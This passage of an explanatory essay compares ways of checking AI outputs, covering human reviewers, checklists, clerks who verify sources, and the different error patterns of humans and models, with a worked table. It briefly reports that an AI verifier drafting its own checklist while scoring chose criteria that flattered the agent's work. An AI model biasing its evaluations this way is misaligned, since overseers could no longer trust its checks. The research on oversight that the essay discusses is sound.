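Shi and colleagues also mention CriticGPT, an AI critic from 2024. It improved people's performance, but people working with it did no better than the AI alone.

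The annotators in the experiment by Rosset and colleagues had a checklist of criteria for each task from the start, but they still missed failures that the verifier then found. The people who checked emissions figures also had a checklist, since the rules for a valid figure appeared at the bottom of every screen. They caught 82% of the errors that were misspelt numbers and about 77% of those that came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the rules. Neither study included people without a checklist, so the lists may have helped somewhat. But a checker who knows to ask whether a figure covers the whole company can still fail to recognise one that doesn't.

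While building their verifier, Rosset and colleagues found that when an AI model wrote a checklist and scored the agent's work in one step, it tended to choose criteria that suited what the agent had done. They therefore had it write the checklist from the task alone. They also removed requirements that the task had never stated, because these led the verifier to penalise good work. Better checklists accounted for about half of the verifier's gains in agreement with people. A firm writing checklists for its staff could take the same precautions, although the researchers tested them only on the AI.

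### Another person or another method

Suppose a firm's reader catches 40 of every 100 errors, and the firm can afford one more check. It could hire a second reader who also catches 40, but only six of the 60 that the first one missed, because they read in the same way. Or it could hire a clerk who only checks whether each source exists and contains the quoted words. The clerk catches 30 of the 100 errors, but 18 of those are ones the first reader missed.

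The table applies this to 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong. The firm rejects an output if either person objects. The second reader rejects ten correct outputs that the first accepted, and the clerk rejects nine because the database is incomplete.

| | One reader | Two readers | Reader and clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 40 | 46 | 58 |
| False rejections | 20 | 30 | 29 |
| Residual error rate | 6.4% | 5.8% | 4.6% |

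The clerk catches fewer errors overall than the second reader but more of the errors that the first check misses, so the clerk is the better addition. When choosing a second check, a firm should therefore consider what share of those missed errors it would catch, which can't be worked out from its overall catch rate.

Adding people of the same kind can still help. Shi and colleagues discovered this by accident when their results included answers from an earlier round of data collection. On one set of factual questions, about seven people had answered each question without AI help, compared with about three who had it. The larger groups were more accurate because more people voted, which made the AI's help look harmful when it wasn't. The researchers removed the extra answers. Adding voters helps only where most people tend to get the answer right, as with any majority vote.

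People and AI models seem to make somewhat different mistakes. In the same study, the errors of unaided committees correlated at 0.41 with a model's errors, while Sonnet's and Gemini's errors correlated at 0.60 with each other. Someone who always knew which answer to believe would have been right on 78% to 79% of the questions when choosing between a committee and a model, but on only 74.9% when choosing between the two models.

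Nobody knows in every case whether the human or the AI is right, and finding a substitute for that knowledge proved difficult. Shi and colleagues tested 260 set-ups of a system that chose between the human's answer and the AI's, mostly by comparing how confident each was. Even with the best selection rule for each set-up, the results averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources alone, because confidence did not show reliably enough which one was right.

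Checkers can settle a disagreement by gathering new evidence instead of relying on anyone's confidence. For example, they can run a program to see whether it crashes, or open a court judgment to see whether it contains the quoted sentence. Changing the question can also help, as it did when football fans estimated the margin of victory instead of choosing a side.

People already vary how they check AI outputs, depending on what the task allows. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of 36 students' conversations with ChatGPT, describes students who ran code to see whether it worked but judged answers about concepts by whether they "sounded right" given what they already knew. Only seven of the 36 showed this kind of checking in their conversations, and the study did not measure how many errors either method caught.

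Checking sources can help people correct a wrong answer they have already accepted. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), one participant asked ChatGPT how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, which thinking harder about the doubling would not have revealed. The participant first judged the answer correct, then checked the sources, noticed the mistake and submitted the right answer. But in 4 of the 30 cases where participants checked sources, they still ended up agreeing with a wrong answer.

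None of these experiments directly compared adding a second reader with adding a second method, and people who use a different method can still all miss the same errors. The programmers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues could run the code, but they relied on much the same simple tests, so a second programmer repeating those tests would have added very little.
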